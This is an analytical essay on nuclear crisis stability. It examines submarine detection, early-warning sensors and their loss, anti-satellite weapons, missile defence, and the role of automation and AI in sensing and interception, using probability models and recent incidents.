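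Those probabilities came largely from the group's judgement. They held a workshop in 2019, listed the fields of science and technology that might matter, and estimated how strongly progress in each would drive progress in the others. Software then combined these estimates with opinions from a sample of technical papers. In the last step of the model, two factors favour transparency, each with a probability of 90%, and one works against it, with a probability of 75%. The conclusion follows closely from those inputs. If transparency instead required five independent advances, each 75% likely, the chance of all five would be only 24%. The group also defined a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect a submarine, which is much easier than tracking every submarine at once. The naval historian Norman Friedman had concluded the opposite in 2019, for the same university project.

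Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START arms treaty, came to share some of the group's worry. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) she writes that she used to doubt that anyone could make the seas transparent. Quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very faint signals, had made her less sure. She expects the main nuclear powers to lose their secure second-strike forces at about the same time, in the early or mid-2040s. She adds that one might argue that equal vulnerability would be stabilising.

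The threshold rule suggests otherwise. Two states that can each destroy the other's whole force both have low thresholds, as in the example of missiles with ten warheads each, and being equal makes neither safer. Gottemoeller herself says that all forces would then have to stand on high alert. The cube law for magnetic fields also weakens her point about quantum sensors, because even an enormous gain in sensitivity adds little range.

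The newest work supports the sceptics. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, new kinds of sonar and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only incrementally. A rough calculation suggests why. If software let a sonar detect a sound half as strong, and sound spread evenly in all directions, the sonar's range would grow by about 40% and the number of sensors needed would halve, reducing Gower's 5 million drones to 2.5 million.

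Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sensors placed in advance at chokepoints could warn of passing submarines, and that software could plan searches and improve tracking. But drones would have to be quiet and long-lasting despite their small size and limited power. He notes that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

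The sceptics have the better case on American submarines in the open ocean for at least the next decade or two, though nobody can say much about the 2050s. That conclusion does not extend to every navy because, as Cote argues, the answer depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where.

### What navies are building

In December 2025 Britain launched Atlantic Bastion, a network of sensors, drones, ships and aircraft to find Russian submarines. By then government and industry had committed £14 million for the year and 26 firms had submitted proposals, according to the Royal Navy. Naval News' *UK DIP Details Platform Types to Underpin Royal Navy Hybrid Force Structure* reports that the government has since promised another £1.5 billion over four years and plans to deploy the first sensors in 2026–27. In April 2026 small firms demonstrated drones for the programme (Royal Navy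 (2026)). UK Defence Journal's *UK developing AI-enabled sonar systems to monitor Atlantic* reports that Britain is also developing software with Australia and the United States to process data from patrol aircraft.

The same network could protect Britain's missile submarines by detecting Russian submarines that try to follow them. The network would threaten Russia's second-strike capability less than its size suggests, because Russia's missile submarines mostly stay in their bastions.

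Australia decided in September 2025 to buy dozens of Ghost Sharks for A$1.7 billion. It plans to use them for surveillance and attack, including against submarines. Their short range makes them better suited to watching a passage than to following a submarine across an ocean.

China is building on a larger scale. In his testimony, Horowitz describes two drone designs, each about 40 metres long, that China was testing in the South China Sea in autumn 2025. Their claimed range is 18,500 kilometres, and the United States has no comparable programme. China's "Transparent Ocean" project would link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use AI to combine the data. Much of it is still research. Horowitz thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes a truly transparent ocean unlikely, but he regards the project as a growing threat to American submarines close to China.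 It would mainly threaten attack submarines, because American missile submarines do not need to go there.

### When an ordinary hunt threatens nuclear forces

In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would hunt Chinese attack submarines to protect its aircraft carriers and supply ships, sometimes in or near the seas where China's missile submarines patrol. The two kinds of submarine can sound alike at a distance, and an American crew that fears a torpedo may fire before it knows which kind it has heard. American forces would probably also attack the ships, aircraft and sensors that guard these patrol areas, because they threaten American submarines.

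Chinese leaders who lost a missile submarine this way would not know whether the United States had meant to sink it, but they would have reason to suspect it had. The US Navy's published strategy in 1986 was to attack Soviet missile submarines even during a conventional war. In 2018 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered", though he could have meant by missile defence. If Beijing expects to lose more submarines by waiting, both its S and its estimate of p rise.

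Autonomous weapons could make such a mistake more likely. During the Cold War the US Navy had a mine called CAPTOR that lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. A modern version, or an armed drone, would have to distinguish an attack submarine from a missile submarine by sound alone, with no way to refer the decision to a human. A navy could reduce the danger by keeping such weapons out of the bastions, but enemy attack submarines could then shelter there. A study of Chinese views, cited by Stefanick, recommends considering such restraint even if it means giving up some conventional advantage.

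This danger is much smaller for the United States. Its missile submarines are probably the quietest nuclear-powered ones in the world and patrol far from the likely fighting, so an enemy hunting other submarines is unlikely to come across one. It also keeps enough of them at sea that it could still launch a second strike if it lost one. Britain's submarines are quiet too, but Britain normally has only one on patrol and has no land-based nuclear weapons. One chance encounter could therefore matter more to Britain than to China, which has hundreds of warheads on land.

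The noise level of China's missile submarines is uncertain. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which date from the 1980s. Newer versions are reportedly quieter, and a retired US Navy intelligence officer testified in 2018 that Americans could not be sure of finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began. If China's navy doubts that its submarines are quiet enough to hide, it has to surround them with other forces, and those forces attract attacks.

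There is even less public evidence about how noisy India's few missile submarines are. Pakistan has no ballistic-missile submarines, but it has tested a nuclear-capable cruise missile meant for its diesel-electric attack submarines. These submarines are quiet on battery power but must come near the surface to run their engines and recharge. The greater danger may be that an Indian captain protecting a convoy cannot tell whether the Pakistani submarine he is chasing carries nuclear weapons.

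### Russia's Poseidon

Russia is developing a different safeguard against losing its ability to retaliate, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. It is more exactly a very large torpedo, about 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 nautical miles. The large submarine *Belgorod* is designed to launch it. When Vladimir Putin unveiled Poseidon in 2018, he presented it and several other new weapons as a reply to American missile defences, which might one day stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Poseidon avoids these defences by travelling underwater. In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test, but outsiders still know little about how close the weapon is to regular service.

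Poseidon would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack from Russian waters. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, it would need almost three days to cover the roughly 7,000 kilometres from the Barents Sea to New York, and it would be loud at that speed. It makes more sense for retaliation against coastal cities. If Russian leaders trust it to reach its targets, they have less reason to fire their missiles on warning of an attack. Horowitz argues more generally that uncrewed nuclear weapons might strengthen a second strike, especially for countries with few launchers.

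That benefit depends on where Russia keeps Poseidon. Horowitz notes that it could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. From there it could reach a port within minutes, so the United States would have a strong reason to hunt for it before a war. Poseidon would be semi-autonomous by the American definition because people would choose its target, but it would have to navigate for days without help. If the launch was a mistake, commanders might be unable to recall it because seawater blocks their radio signals.

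## Warning aircraft, radars and satellites

Unlike submarines at sea, bombers and launch-on-warning missiles depend on infrared satellites, ground radars and airborne warning aircraft to detect an attack in time. An attacker that blinds those sensors can destroy more of the bombers and missiles without improving its own weapons.

### What each sensor sees

Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines. They can spot launches worldwide and usually give the first sign of an attack, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Many of them orbit 36,000 kilometres above the equator, matching the Earth's rotation so that they always view the same side of it. But a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and after that the satellite has much less heat to track.

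Large ground radars pick up the warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. Each radar faces a fixed direction, so an attacker can try to approach from another direction. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes a 1967 Soviet system that would have sent warheads south over Antarctica because American warning radars faced north. Vladimir Putin has revived the idea, with a test in May 2026.

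Airborne warning aircraft look for low-flying threats, such as cruise missiles, bombers and larger drones, which the curve of the Earth hides from radars on the ground. The greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can see a target is roughly

4.1 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. If a cruise missile flies at 50 metres, a radar on a 20-metre mast can see it from 47 kilometres away, while a powerful radar in an aircraft at 9,000 metres can see it from about 420. At 800 kilometres an hour, the missile needs three and a half minutes to cover the shorter distance and 31 minutes to cover the longer one.

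| Sensor | What it sees | Approximate time left before impact | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | Rocket engines, almost anywhere on Earth | Up to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, often 10 to 15 for a submarine's missile | Loses most missiles when their engines stop |
| Ground early-warning radar | Ballistic missiles above the horizon, thousands of kilometres away | 15 minutes for an intercontinental missile | Cannot move, and misses low-flying weapons |
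| Airborne warning aircraft | Aircraft, cruise missiles and larger drones | 30 minutes for a cruise missile | Has to land, and most air forces own only a few |

The United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radars before it treats an attack as real, because a fault that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. If it loses either, its leaders have to judge whether an attack is real from the other alone.

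### How a lost sensor changes the odds

Suppose a sensor fails in 90% of periods with an attack, because attackers usually blind it first, and in 10% of periods without one, because of storms, breakdowns or software faults. If a government believes there is a 1% chance of attack in a given period, it would expect attacks in 10 of 1,000 such periods, with the sensor failing in nine of them. The sensor would also fail in 99 of the 990 peaceful periods. Only nine of the 108 failures come with an attack, so losing the sensor should raise the government's estimate from 1% to about 8%.

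Now suppose the government is in a crisis and already believes the chance of an attack is 10%. Of 1,000 periods, 100 contain an attack, and the sensor fails in 90 of them. It also fails in 90 of the 900 peaceful periods. Half of all failures therefore occur during an attack, so a failure raises the government's estimate to 50%. Under the threshold rule, a government with an F/S of 0.3 would strike first after a radar failure in a crisis but not after the same failure in quiet times.

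Both failure rates are guesses. An attacker that wants surprise may leave the sensors alone until its missiles are in the air, because blinding the sensors earlier would reveal the attack. In a conventional war, both sides may attack radars every week, so many failures may be unrelated to a nuclear strike. The table shows how much these possibilities matter.

| Sensor fails before a real attack | Sensor fails without one | A 1% estimate becomes | A 10% estimate becomes |
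|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 8% | 50% |
| 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 5% | 36% |
| 90% of the time | 60% of the time | 1.5% | 14% |

The last row resembles a long conventional war. Each loss is weak evidence in such a war, but the war itself makes 10% a more realistic starting point than 1%.

Suppose a radar fails and a government puts the chance that it is under attack at 50%. If its backup satellites, which would detect 95% of attacks, show nothing, that chance falls to about 5%. The satellites can rule out only missiles that the enemy has already launched, so a nervous government would have to keep watching for some time after the radar failed. If it loses the satellites as well, it can't check whether missiles are on their way.

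### Attacks on warning aircraft

Russia's A-50 is a converted transport aircraft with a large rotating radar on its back. Ukraine said it shot one down over the Sea of Azov in January 2024 and another over southern Russia about six weeks later. Moscow did not publicly confirm either loss, but most outside analysts accept that both happened. Russia probably had fewer than ten in service. Ukrainian drones also reached A-50s on the ground during Spider Web.

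The A-50 directs fighters and helps air defences find low-flying missiles, so Ukraine had an obvious conventional reason to attack it. The losses also left Russia less able to detect incoming NATO cruise missiles, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This may have been because a disarming strike still seemed very unlikely. If Russian leaders thought the chance of one that month was one in 10,000, even a ninefold increase would leave it below one in 1,000.

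The United States lost a warning aircraft in the 2026 war with Iran. On March 27, Iranian missiles and drones hit Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and damaged an E-3 Sentry (Scanlon 2026, *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*). Central Command declined to comment, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key E-3 AWACS Damaged in Iranian Attack on Saudi Air Base* cites people familiar with the attack and an image of the aircraft. RBC-Ukraine's *Iran destroys high-value US reconnaissance aircraft* reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, the $300 million aircraft could no longer fly. Army Recognition's *US suffers first-ever combat loss of E-3 Sentry early warning aircraft* reports that the BBC also confirmed the loss. The United States had only about 16 E-3s and had sent nearly 40% of them to the region.

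Iran struck radars first. In the first two days, it hit American radar installations in Kuwait and Bahrain, along with portable radars in Saudi Arabia and Jordan, according to an Associated Press investigation of satellite images (Ynetnews, *First the radars, then the rest*, 2026). One of these radars was the main sensor for an American missile-defence battery in Jordan, which could not search for targets without it. Air Force Times says the strike apparently destroyed it. The investigation counted more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 sites by the end of August (ABC News, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, 2026).

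Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Scanlon that the choice of radars, tankers and a warning aircraft was "not random". Iran seems to have wanted to clear the way for its later missiles and to hamper American air operations. The United States had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. If China attacked American bases in Japan in the same order and for the same reasons, the United States could not rule out a nuclear strike so easily.

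### Would drones be steadier?

Both Ukraine and Iran gained a lot by hitting a few expensive aircraft. In 2025 the Pentagon tried to cancel the E-7, the crewed successor to the E-3, because it argued that the E-7 would not survive a modern war. Congress kept the programme going. That June the American firm General Atomics and Sweden's Saab announced plans to put a warning radar on the MQ-9B, a large drone.

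A drone carries none of the dozen or more specialists who work aboard an E-3, so software or people on the ground must do their work. Automated track identification handles much of it. The software joins successive radar echoes into a track, compares the object's speed, height, route and radio signals with those of known aircraft and missiles, and labels it as friendly, hostile or unknown. A weak data link can carry these labels much more easily than raw radar data. Commanders may then see only the labels, as with AI-assisted sensing of launchers.

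A radar's coverage shrinks more slowly than its power. Its range grows with the fourth root of its power, so a radar with a sixteenth of the power and the same antenna has half the range. Four of them cover the same area as the original with a quarter of the total power. Drones also carry smaller antennas, so a commander would need more than four.

Suppose an air force replaces one aircraft with ten drones and needs any six of them for adequate coverage. If an enemy has a 30% chance of shooting down the aircraft, and the same independent chance of shooting down each drone, the drones maintain coverage 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the aircraft. Air forces also lose drones to accidents and bad weather, so the loss of one is weak evidence of a nuclear attack. Both effects should make a crisis more stable.

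But drones, too, may fail together. If all ten depend on one data link or run the same faulty program, a single jammer or bug could disable the whole network at once. To the government relying on it, that would look much more like a planned attack than the loss of one aircraft would.

An enemy may also be more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it, and said that a pilot on board would have made a big difference. His restraint helped contain that crisis, but other governments may conclude from it that they can attack unmanned sensors at little risk.

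A rival also cannot easily distinguish a drone watching for cruise missiles from one searching for mobile launchers. Dispersed sensors would probably make a crisis more stable if they used several kinds of data link and stayed over their owner's territory. Moving them towards the rival's missile bases would greatly alarm the rival for only a slight improvement in warning.

### Ukraine's strikes on early-warning radars

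In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in Russia's network for detecting nuclear missiles. Satellite pictures showed damage to a radar building at Armavir, in the south-west. The other site, near Orsk, is about 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine, and the extent of the damage there was less clear.

An American official told *The Washington Post* that the United States worried that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. The official said the radar sites had not supported the war against Ukraine, but a Ukrainian official told the newspaper that Russia used such radars to monitor Ukrainian military activity, especially missiles and drones.

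That claim is doubtful for Orsk, whose radar faces away from Ukraine, but more plausible for Armavir. Ukraine was then firing American-made ballistic missiles at Crimea, and a radar built to detect nuclear missiles may have been able to detect some of them. Russia could not have been sure whether Ukraine wanted to protect those missiles or to damage Russia's nuclear warning system.

Russia's nuclear doctrine already included a clause on attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the space agency, blamed Washington. The Russian government reacted far more mildly than the doctrine allowed. Armavir had another radar, the rest of the network still covered the northern approaches, and Russia had some warning satellites.

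The attack was therefore a narrow test, because Russia tolerated damage to only one part of its warning system, inflicted by a non-nuclear state in a war already two years old. If several radars had failed within an hour while American bombers were in the air, Russian leaders would have had far more reason to fear a disarming strike.

### Weapons against satellites

Thirteen countries are developing ways to attack satellites, according to the *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), an annual review by the Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026), by the report's editors, notes that states have used only non-destructive methods in actual conflicts.

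Missiles fired from the ground are the easiest anti-satellite weapons to notice. China used one to destroy its own satellite in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021. Both satellites were in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. Anti-satellite tests by four countries have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which the Secure World Foundation counts 2,773 still in orbit. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, China fired an object to 30,000 kilometres in 2013 and probably intends to reach satellites at 36,000. A missile needs about five hours to climb that high, so the owner of a warning satellite might have time to move it, or at least to tell the country's leaders why it is about to go silent.

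Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise. It doesn't damage the satellite, and it stops when the jammer is switched off. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes the jamming of satellite navigation as rampant. A jammer can also block the link that carries an infrared sensor's data to the ground, though it can't blind the sensor itself. Operators who lose that link may need time to work out whether the cause is jamming, a broken antenna or a cyberattack, and in a nuclear crisis they may have only minutes.

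Ground-based lasers can dazzle or damage a satellite's sensors. Since 2018 Russia has placed lasers called Peresvet with five of its missile divisions. The Space Force says they can hide missile movements by blinding satellites. Used this way, the lasers protect mobile launchers by making them harder for an attacker to find. This could make a first strike less tempting, unless the United States interpreted the blinding as cover for a Russian launch.

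The Space Force fact sheet covers only Chinese and Russian weapons. In September 2026 the air force secretary, Troy Meink, revealed that the United States also had weapons in orbit, but did not say what kind (Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force Secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). The head of the Space Force attributed the disclosure to Russian and Chinese advances (Novelly (2026), in *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*). Rivals now know that the weapons exist but not which of their satellites are in danger.

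### Satellites that approach other satellites

A satellite can approach another to inspect it, refuel it, move it or destroy it, and from a distance these approaches can look alike. In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite into a higher orbit. A satellite able to do that could presumably also tow away a working one.

In May 2026 Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that supplies Ukraine with images. The general in charge of US Space Command had said in April that Russia was fielding operational weapons of this type. Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026) says the general was almost certainly referring to Nivelir, a programme whose satellites shadow American spy satellites and have released smaller craft. The United States also approaches other countries' satellites. Samson and Brett report that American inspection satellites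 passed close to three Chinese satellites in the TJS series, which outside analysts think includes missile-warning satellites.

A satellite that is already close to its target gives much less warning than a missile. If it starts 50 kilometres away and closes at 100 metres a second, it arrives in just over eight minutes. A country could place one near each of an enemy's warning satellites in peacetime and claim that its satellites were for inspection.

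Onboard control means that software on the approaching satellite measures the distance to the target, often with cameras or lasers, and fires the thrusters itself. Soviet spacecraft first docked automatically in 1967. Onboard control is useful because controllers can't always reach a satellite, especially one in low orbit that passes over each ground station for only a few minutes. But it can fail. In 2005 a NASA spacecraft called DART miscalculated its position while approaching another satellite without human help, and bumped into that satellite.

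The Space Force does not specify whether software or ground controllers steered the Russian and Chinese satellites on its list. *China demonstrated 'satellite dogfighting,' Space Force general says* (Albon, 2025) describes a 2024 Chinese demonstration with five satellites, and the Space Force does not specify what steered those either. These manoeuvres show that the satellites can get close to other satellites, but they aren't evidence of autonomous weapons.

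Autonomy would matter most in an attack on several satellites at once, because controllers might not be in contact with every attacker at the right moment. It would also let a country manage more close approaches on an ordinary day, which would lead to more accidents. In a crisis, a collision like DART's could easily look deliberate if it involved a missile-warning satellite.

China has since tested a faster weapon. In October 2026 its satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether the projectile hit. Trevithick and Altman's *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed China had tested a space weapon. Some American officials see the weapon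 as a threat to satellites too, and its projectile would not need to approach a target slowly.

### Acton's argument about entanglement

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest case that attacks on warning and command systems could start a nuclear war that neither side wants. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) begins with four trends. Non-nuclear weapons are getting better at reaching these systems. The systems increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States has cut its backups to save money. China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack such systems in a conventional war.

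In a war over Taiwan, American warning satellites could detect Chinese conventional missiles and alert the bases and ships in their path, so China would have a good conventional military reason to disable them. But these satellites also watch for nuclear missiles. A Carnegie Endowment (2018) analysis warned that the United States would soon rely on only six satellites for warning and four for communicating with its nuclear forces. Acton calls such strikes "incidental attacks" because the damage to nuclear forces is a side effect.

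Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which the damage might lead to nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability.** The victim fears that it will lose its nuclear forces if it does not fire them. In the threshold rule, its S rises. Acton thinks this danger would grow for China if it decided to launch its missiles on warning, because it would then depend on sensors that the United States might attack for conventional reasons.
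- **Misinterpreted warning.** The victim takes an attack with a conventional purpose as preparation for a nuclear one, so its p rises. This is the sensor-loss calculation again. Cyber operations are especially easy to misread, since a victim who finds an intruder in its warning network may not know whether the intruder came to spy or to destroy.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The United States fears that if it waits, it will lose the sensors and communications it needs to destroy enemy nuclear forces, so it acts before the war turns nuclear.

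The last of these doesn't require anyone to expect a surprise attack. The threshold rule still applies, but p is now the chance that the war turns nuclear anyway. If American leaders believe that a strike now would hold their losses to 60, and that they would lose 90 in a nuclear war fought after their satellites are gone, striking now gives them lower expected losses once that chance exceeds 60/90, about 67%.

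Acton stresses that the United States could not disarm Russia or China. Realistic losses might be 95 now and 97 later, which would raise the threshold to 98% and make an early strike pointless. The danger is that a president might believe the more hopeful figures. Acton suspects that political leaders may not fully understand how badly damage limitation would probably fail.

New conventional weapons could make these risks worse. Warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of long-range gliding missiles. Acton argues that if the United States deployed such missiles with conventional warheads, it would gain a reason to attack Russian and perhaps Chinese warning satellites that had played no part in conventional war before. Longer-range conventional ballistic missiles would also give it a reason to attack ground radars.

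Russia has lost warning aircraft and had a warning radar damaged, and the United States has lost an E-3 and several radars, all without anyone using a nuclear weapon. These cases are some evidence against Acton's argument, because they show that governments can absorb such losses calmly when they have backups and a plausible conventional explanation. But neither Ukraine nor Iran could have followed up with a nuclear strike. The closest case between two nuclear states is from 2025, when India claimed to have shot down a Pakistani warning aircraft. Acton's argument concerns wars among China, Russia and the United States, and there is no record of such wars to test it against.

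### Spreading the satellites out

A more promising reply is that the United States need not keep relying on six satellites. The Pentagon has begun launching missile-warning satellites into low orbit and plans to have dozens there. Each covers only a small part of the Earth at a time but circles the planet in about an hour and a half, so losing one slightly reduces coverage everywhere instead of leaving one region unmonitored.

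If a network of 100 satellites still works with 70, an attacker has to destroy 31 to disable it, and an incidental attack on two or three would hardly matter. Such an attack would also be less frightening, because operators of large networks regularly lose satellites to ordinary faults. Large networks are therefore a good answer to the limited, non-nuclear attacks that worry Acton most.

It is weaker against an attack on the whole network. The Space Force says that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten all satellites. FPRI describes serious Russian thinking about disabling all of low orbit in a nuclear conflict. A nuclear explosion in orbit would also damage Russian satellites, and nobody would mistake it for conventional war, so Russia is unlikely to start a limited conflict with one. A cyberattack is more plausible. In February 2022, as Russia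 invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of the satellite company Viasat's ground terminals without attacking any satellites.

A large network may also attract attacks. Satellites that can track conventional missiles closely enough to guide interceptors are more useful in a conventional war than older satellites, so an enemy has more reason to attack them.

Not every country can build a large network of warning satellites. China probably could, since it is already launching large communications networks and aims for 140 launches in 2026. Russia managed only 17 launches in 2025. It will probably keep relying on a few warning satellites and on radars like the one at Armavir, while the United States, the country it fears most, becomes harder to blind.

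## Missile defence and the combined effect

A state that strikes first does not have to destroy every enemy missile if it can shoot down the few that survive. A defence far too small to stop a full attack could therefore make a first strike more tempting.

Suppose the state attacking the 40 launchers also has a defence with a 70% chance of stopping each warhead. After the weaker first strike, which left 24 launchers on average, an average of 7.2 warheads arrive. After the stronger one, which left 7.6, only 2.3 arrive. The chance that none arrives is 0.02% after the weaker strike and about 10% after the stronger one.

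These figures are for a defence with an interceptor for every warhead. The table also includes a defence with only 15 interceptors, each fired at a different warhead. As before, each warhead that gets through destroys a tenth of what is left.

| Defence | Arrivals if the enemy fires all 40 | Arrivals after the weaker first strike | Arrivals after the stronger first strike | Threshold for the stronger first strike |
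|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 24 | 7.6 | 0.54 |
| 15 interceptors | 29.5 | 13.5 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| One interceptor per warhead | 12 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 0.29 |

Even a small defence can do harm. The 15 interceptors are nearly useless against all 40 warheads, because the state would still lose about 95% of its value. After the stronger first strike, however, they do as well as the large defence, because more than 15 warheads rarely survive. They also lower the threshold more than the large defence does, because the large defence also protects a government that waits.

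In a chapter of Dorminey and Gomez's *America's Nuclear Crossroads* (2019), Eric Gomez similarly argues that American missile defences offer little protection by themselves but look much more menacing alongside a large force of accurate offensive weapons. He thinks fear of this combination drives Chinese and Russian behaviour more than the defences' technical failings do.

### Why a leader might still refuse

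A 10% chance that no warheads arrive still leaves a 90% chance that at least one does. In the stronger case there is also about a one-in-five chance that four or more arrive. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. Even with a threshold of 0.21, a president who sees a one-in-twenty chance of an attack should wait, because 0.05 is well below that threshold.

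The president would also have to trust the 70% figure. By December 2018, according to Gomez, the only American system built to stop intercontinental missiles had hit its target in 10 of 18 tests. Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the odds if their misses are independent. Four interceptors that each hit 55% of the time would then stop a warhead 96% of the time. But the American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors add nothing if they share a design flaw or all chase the same decoy.

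If the 70% defence either stops every warhead or stops none, an average of 2.3 warheads still arrive, but the chance that none arrives rises to 70%. The other 30% of the time, all seven or eight surviving warheads get through.

### What software decides, and the Patriot losses

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track the missile, assign interceptors and fire them. The American homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Satellites and forward radars would detect a launch within a minute. Other radars would then follow the warhead and any decoys as they coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for people to decide whether to fire.

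Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which is 1.4 metres long and destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The kill vehicle's computer selects which object to hit by comparing its infrared sensor's readings with stored information about how a warhead should look. The kill vehicle and its target approach each other at 10 kilometres a second, so the gap between them would shrink by 10 kilometres if a person took one second to react.

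Batteries that defend a base or a city against shorter-range missiles have much less time to respond, so their software also identifies most targets and can fire at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery's software classed a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery had no data link to other units that might have recognised the aircraft. On April 2, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and Patriot missiles then hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

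People supervised the batteries in both cases. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the army had trained its operators to trust the software, and that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two losses amount to an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a test. They are good evidence that a person with a minute to decide and no independent information may improve very little on the software alone.

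### Shooting missiles down as they climb

During its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines burn, a missile is easiest to see and has not yet released any decoys. But it is hard to get an interceptor close enough in time. In 2017 the American physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol proposed keeping large drones armed with fast interceptors off North Korea's coast.

The American Physical Society assessed interceptors launched from drones at an altitude of 15 kilometres. To protect the whole continental United States from North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, an interceptor would have to hit the missile within about 260 seconds of its launch. An interceptor that reaches 5 kilometres a second could do this from a strip of sea about 100 kilometres offshore. If North Korean air defences pushed the drones back to 200 kilometres, they would have almost nowhere to launch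 from. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out much sooner, so the limit falls to 145 seconds. The drones would then have no safe position from which to protect Boston against a missile launched from the north-west or north-centre of North Korea.

Even these results assume that the interceptor leaves as soon as the sensors can calculate where to send it, 45 to 65 seconds after the missile's launch. Waiting another 30 seconds for a human decision would shorten the interceptor's reach against a Hwasong-15 by about 120 kilometres.

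Satellites could carry interceptors over places that drones cannot reach, such as China's inland silo fields, but they have the same problem. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) uses a simple model in which an interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the burn time the missile has left when the interceptor is fired. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, an interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second reaches 340 kilometres if it is fired after 15 seconds and 220 kilometres if it is fired after 45. The area it covers shrinks by more than half, so to allow 30 more seconds for human judgement, the owner must buy about 2.4 times as many satellites.

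Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second system would leave almost no time to decide and might attack peaceful space launches. China plans 140 launches in 2026. At that rate, software that misread one launch in a thousand would try to shoot down a Chinese space rocket about once every seven years.

A state that strikes first largely escapes this problem. It knows that any missile rising from enemy territory in the next hour is probably retaliation, so it can let the system fire by itself. It also knows which day it will need its drones, while a state that only wants to protect itself has to keep them in the air all year. Boost-phase defence is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a defender, and a rival that sees these drones gathering off its coast has reason to worry.

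### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Until then, American homeland missile defence had been meant mainly to stop a small attack by a country like North Korea.

The plan has since become more modest, at least for the next few years. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said its priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing sensors and interceptors, and the second, due in 2035, would add newer technologies such as lasers. The Pentagon has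 not published the full design.

The programme has one announced site, at Fort Story in Virginia. It had held two large tests by August. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had passed "with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details. Guetlein called one of the tests "a fraction" of what the programme must do by 2028.

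Space-based interceptors are further behind. Twelve companies have passed the first of four stages in a prize competition. That stage covered designs and ground tests of components. Flight tests begin in 2027, and the Arms Control Association's *Space Force Seeks Space Interceptor Prototypes* (2025) gives June 2029 as the deadline for an interception.

Officials describe AI's role only in general terms. Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026) reports that a system called ApexR gathers data from the sensors and uses AI to interpret it during operations. Guetlein has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce". Nothing public indicates whether software will be able to fire without a person's approval. Outsiders cannot judge this until the Pentagon reveals how quickly it expects space interceptors to fire, since a system that had to fire within 15 seconds could hardly wait for a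 person to approve.

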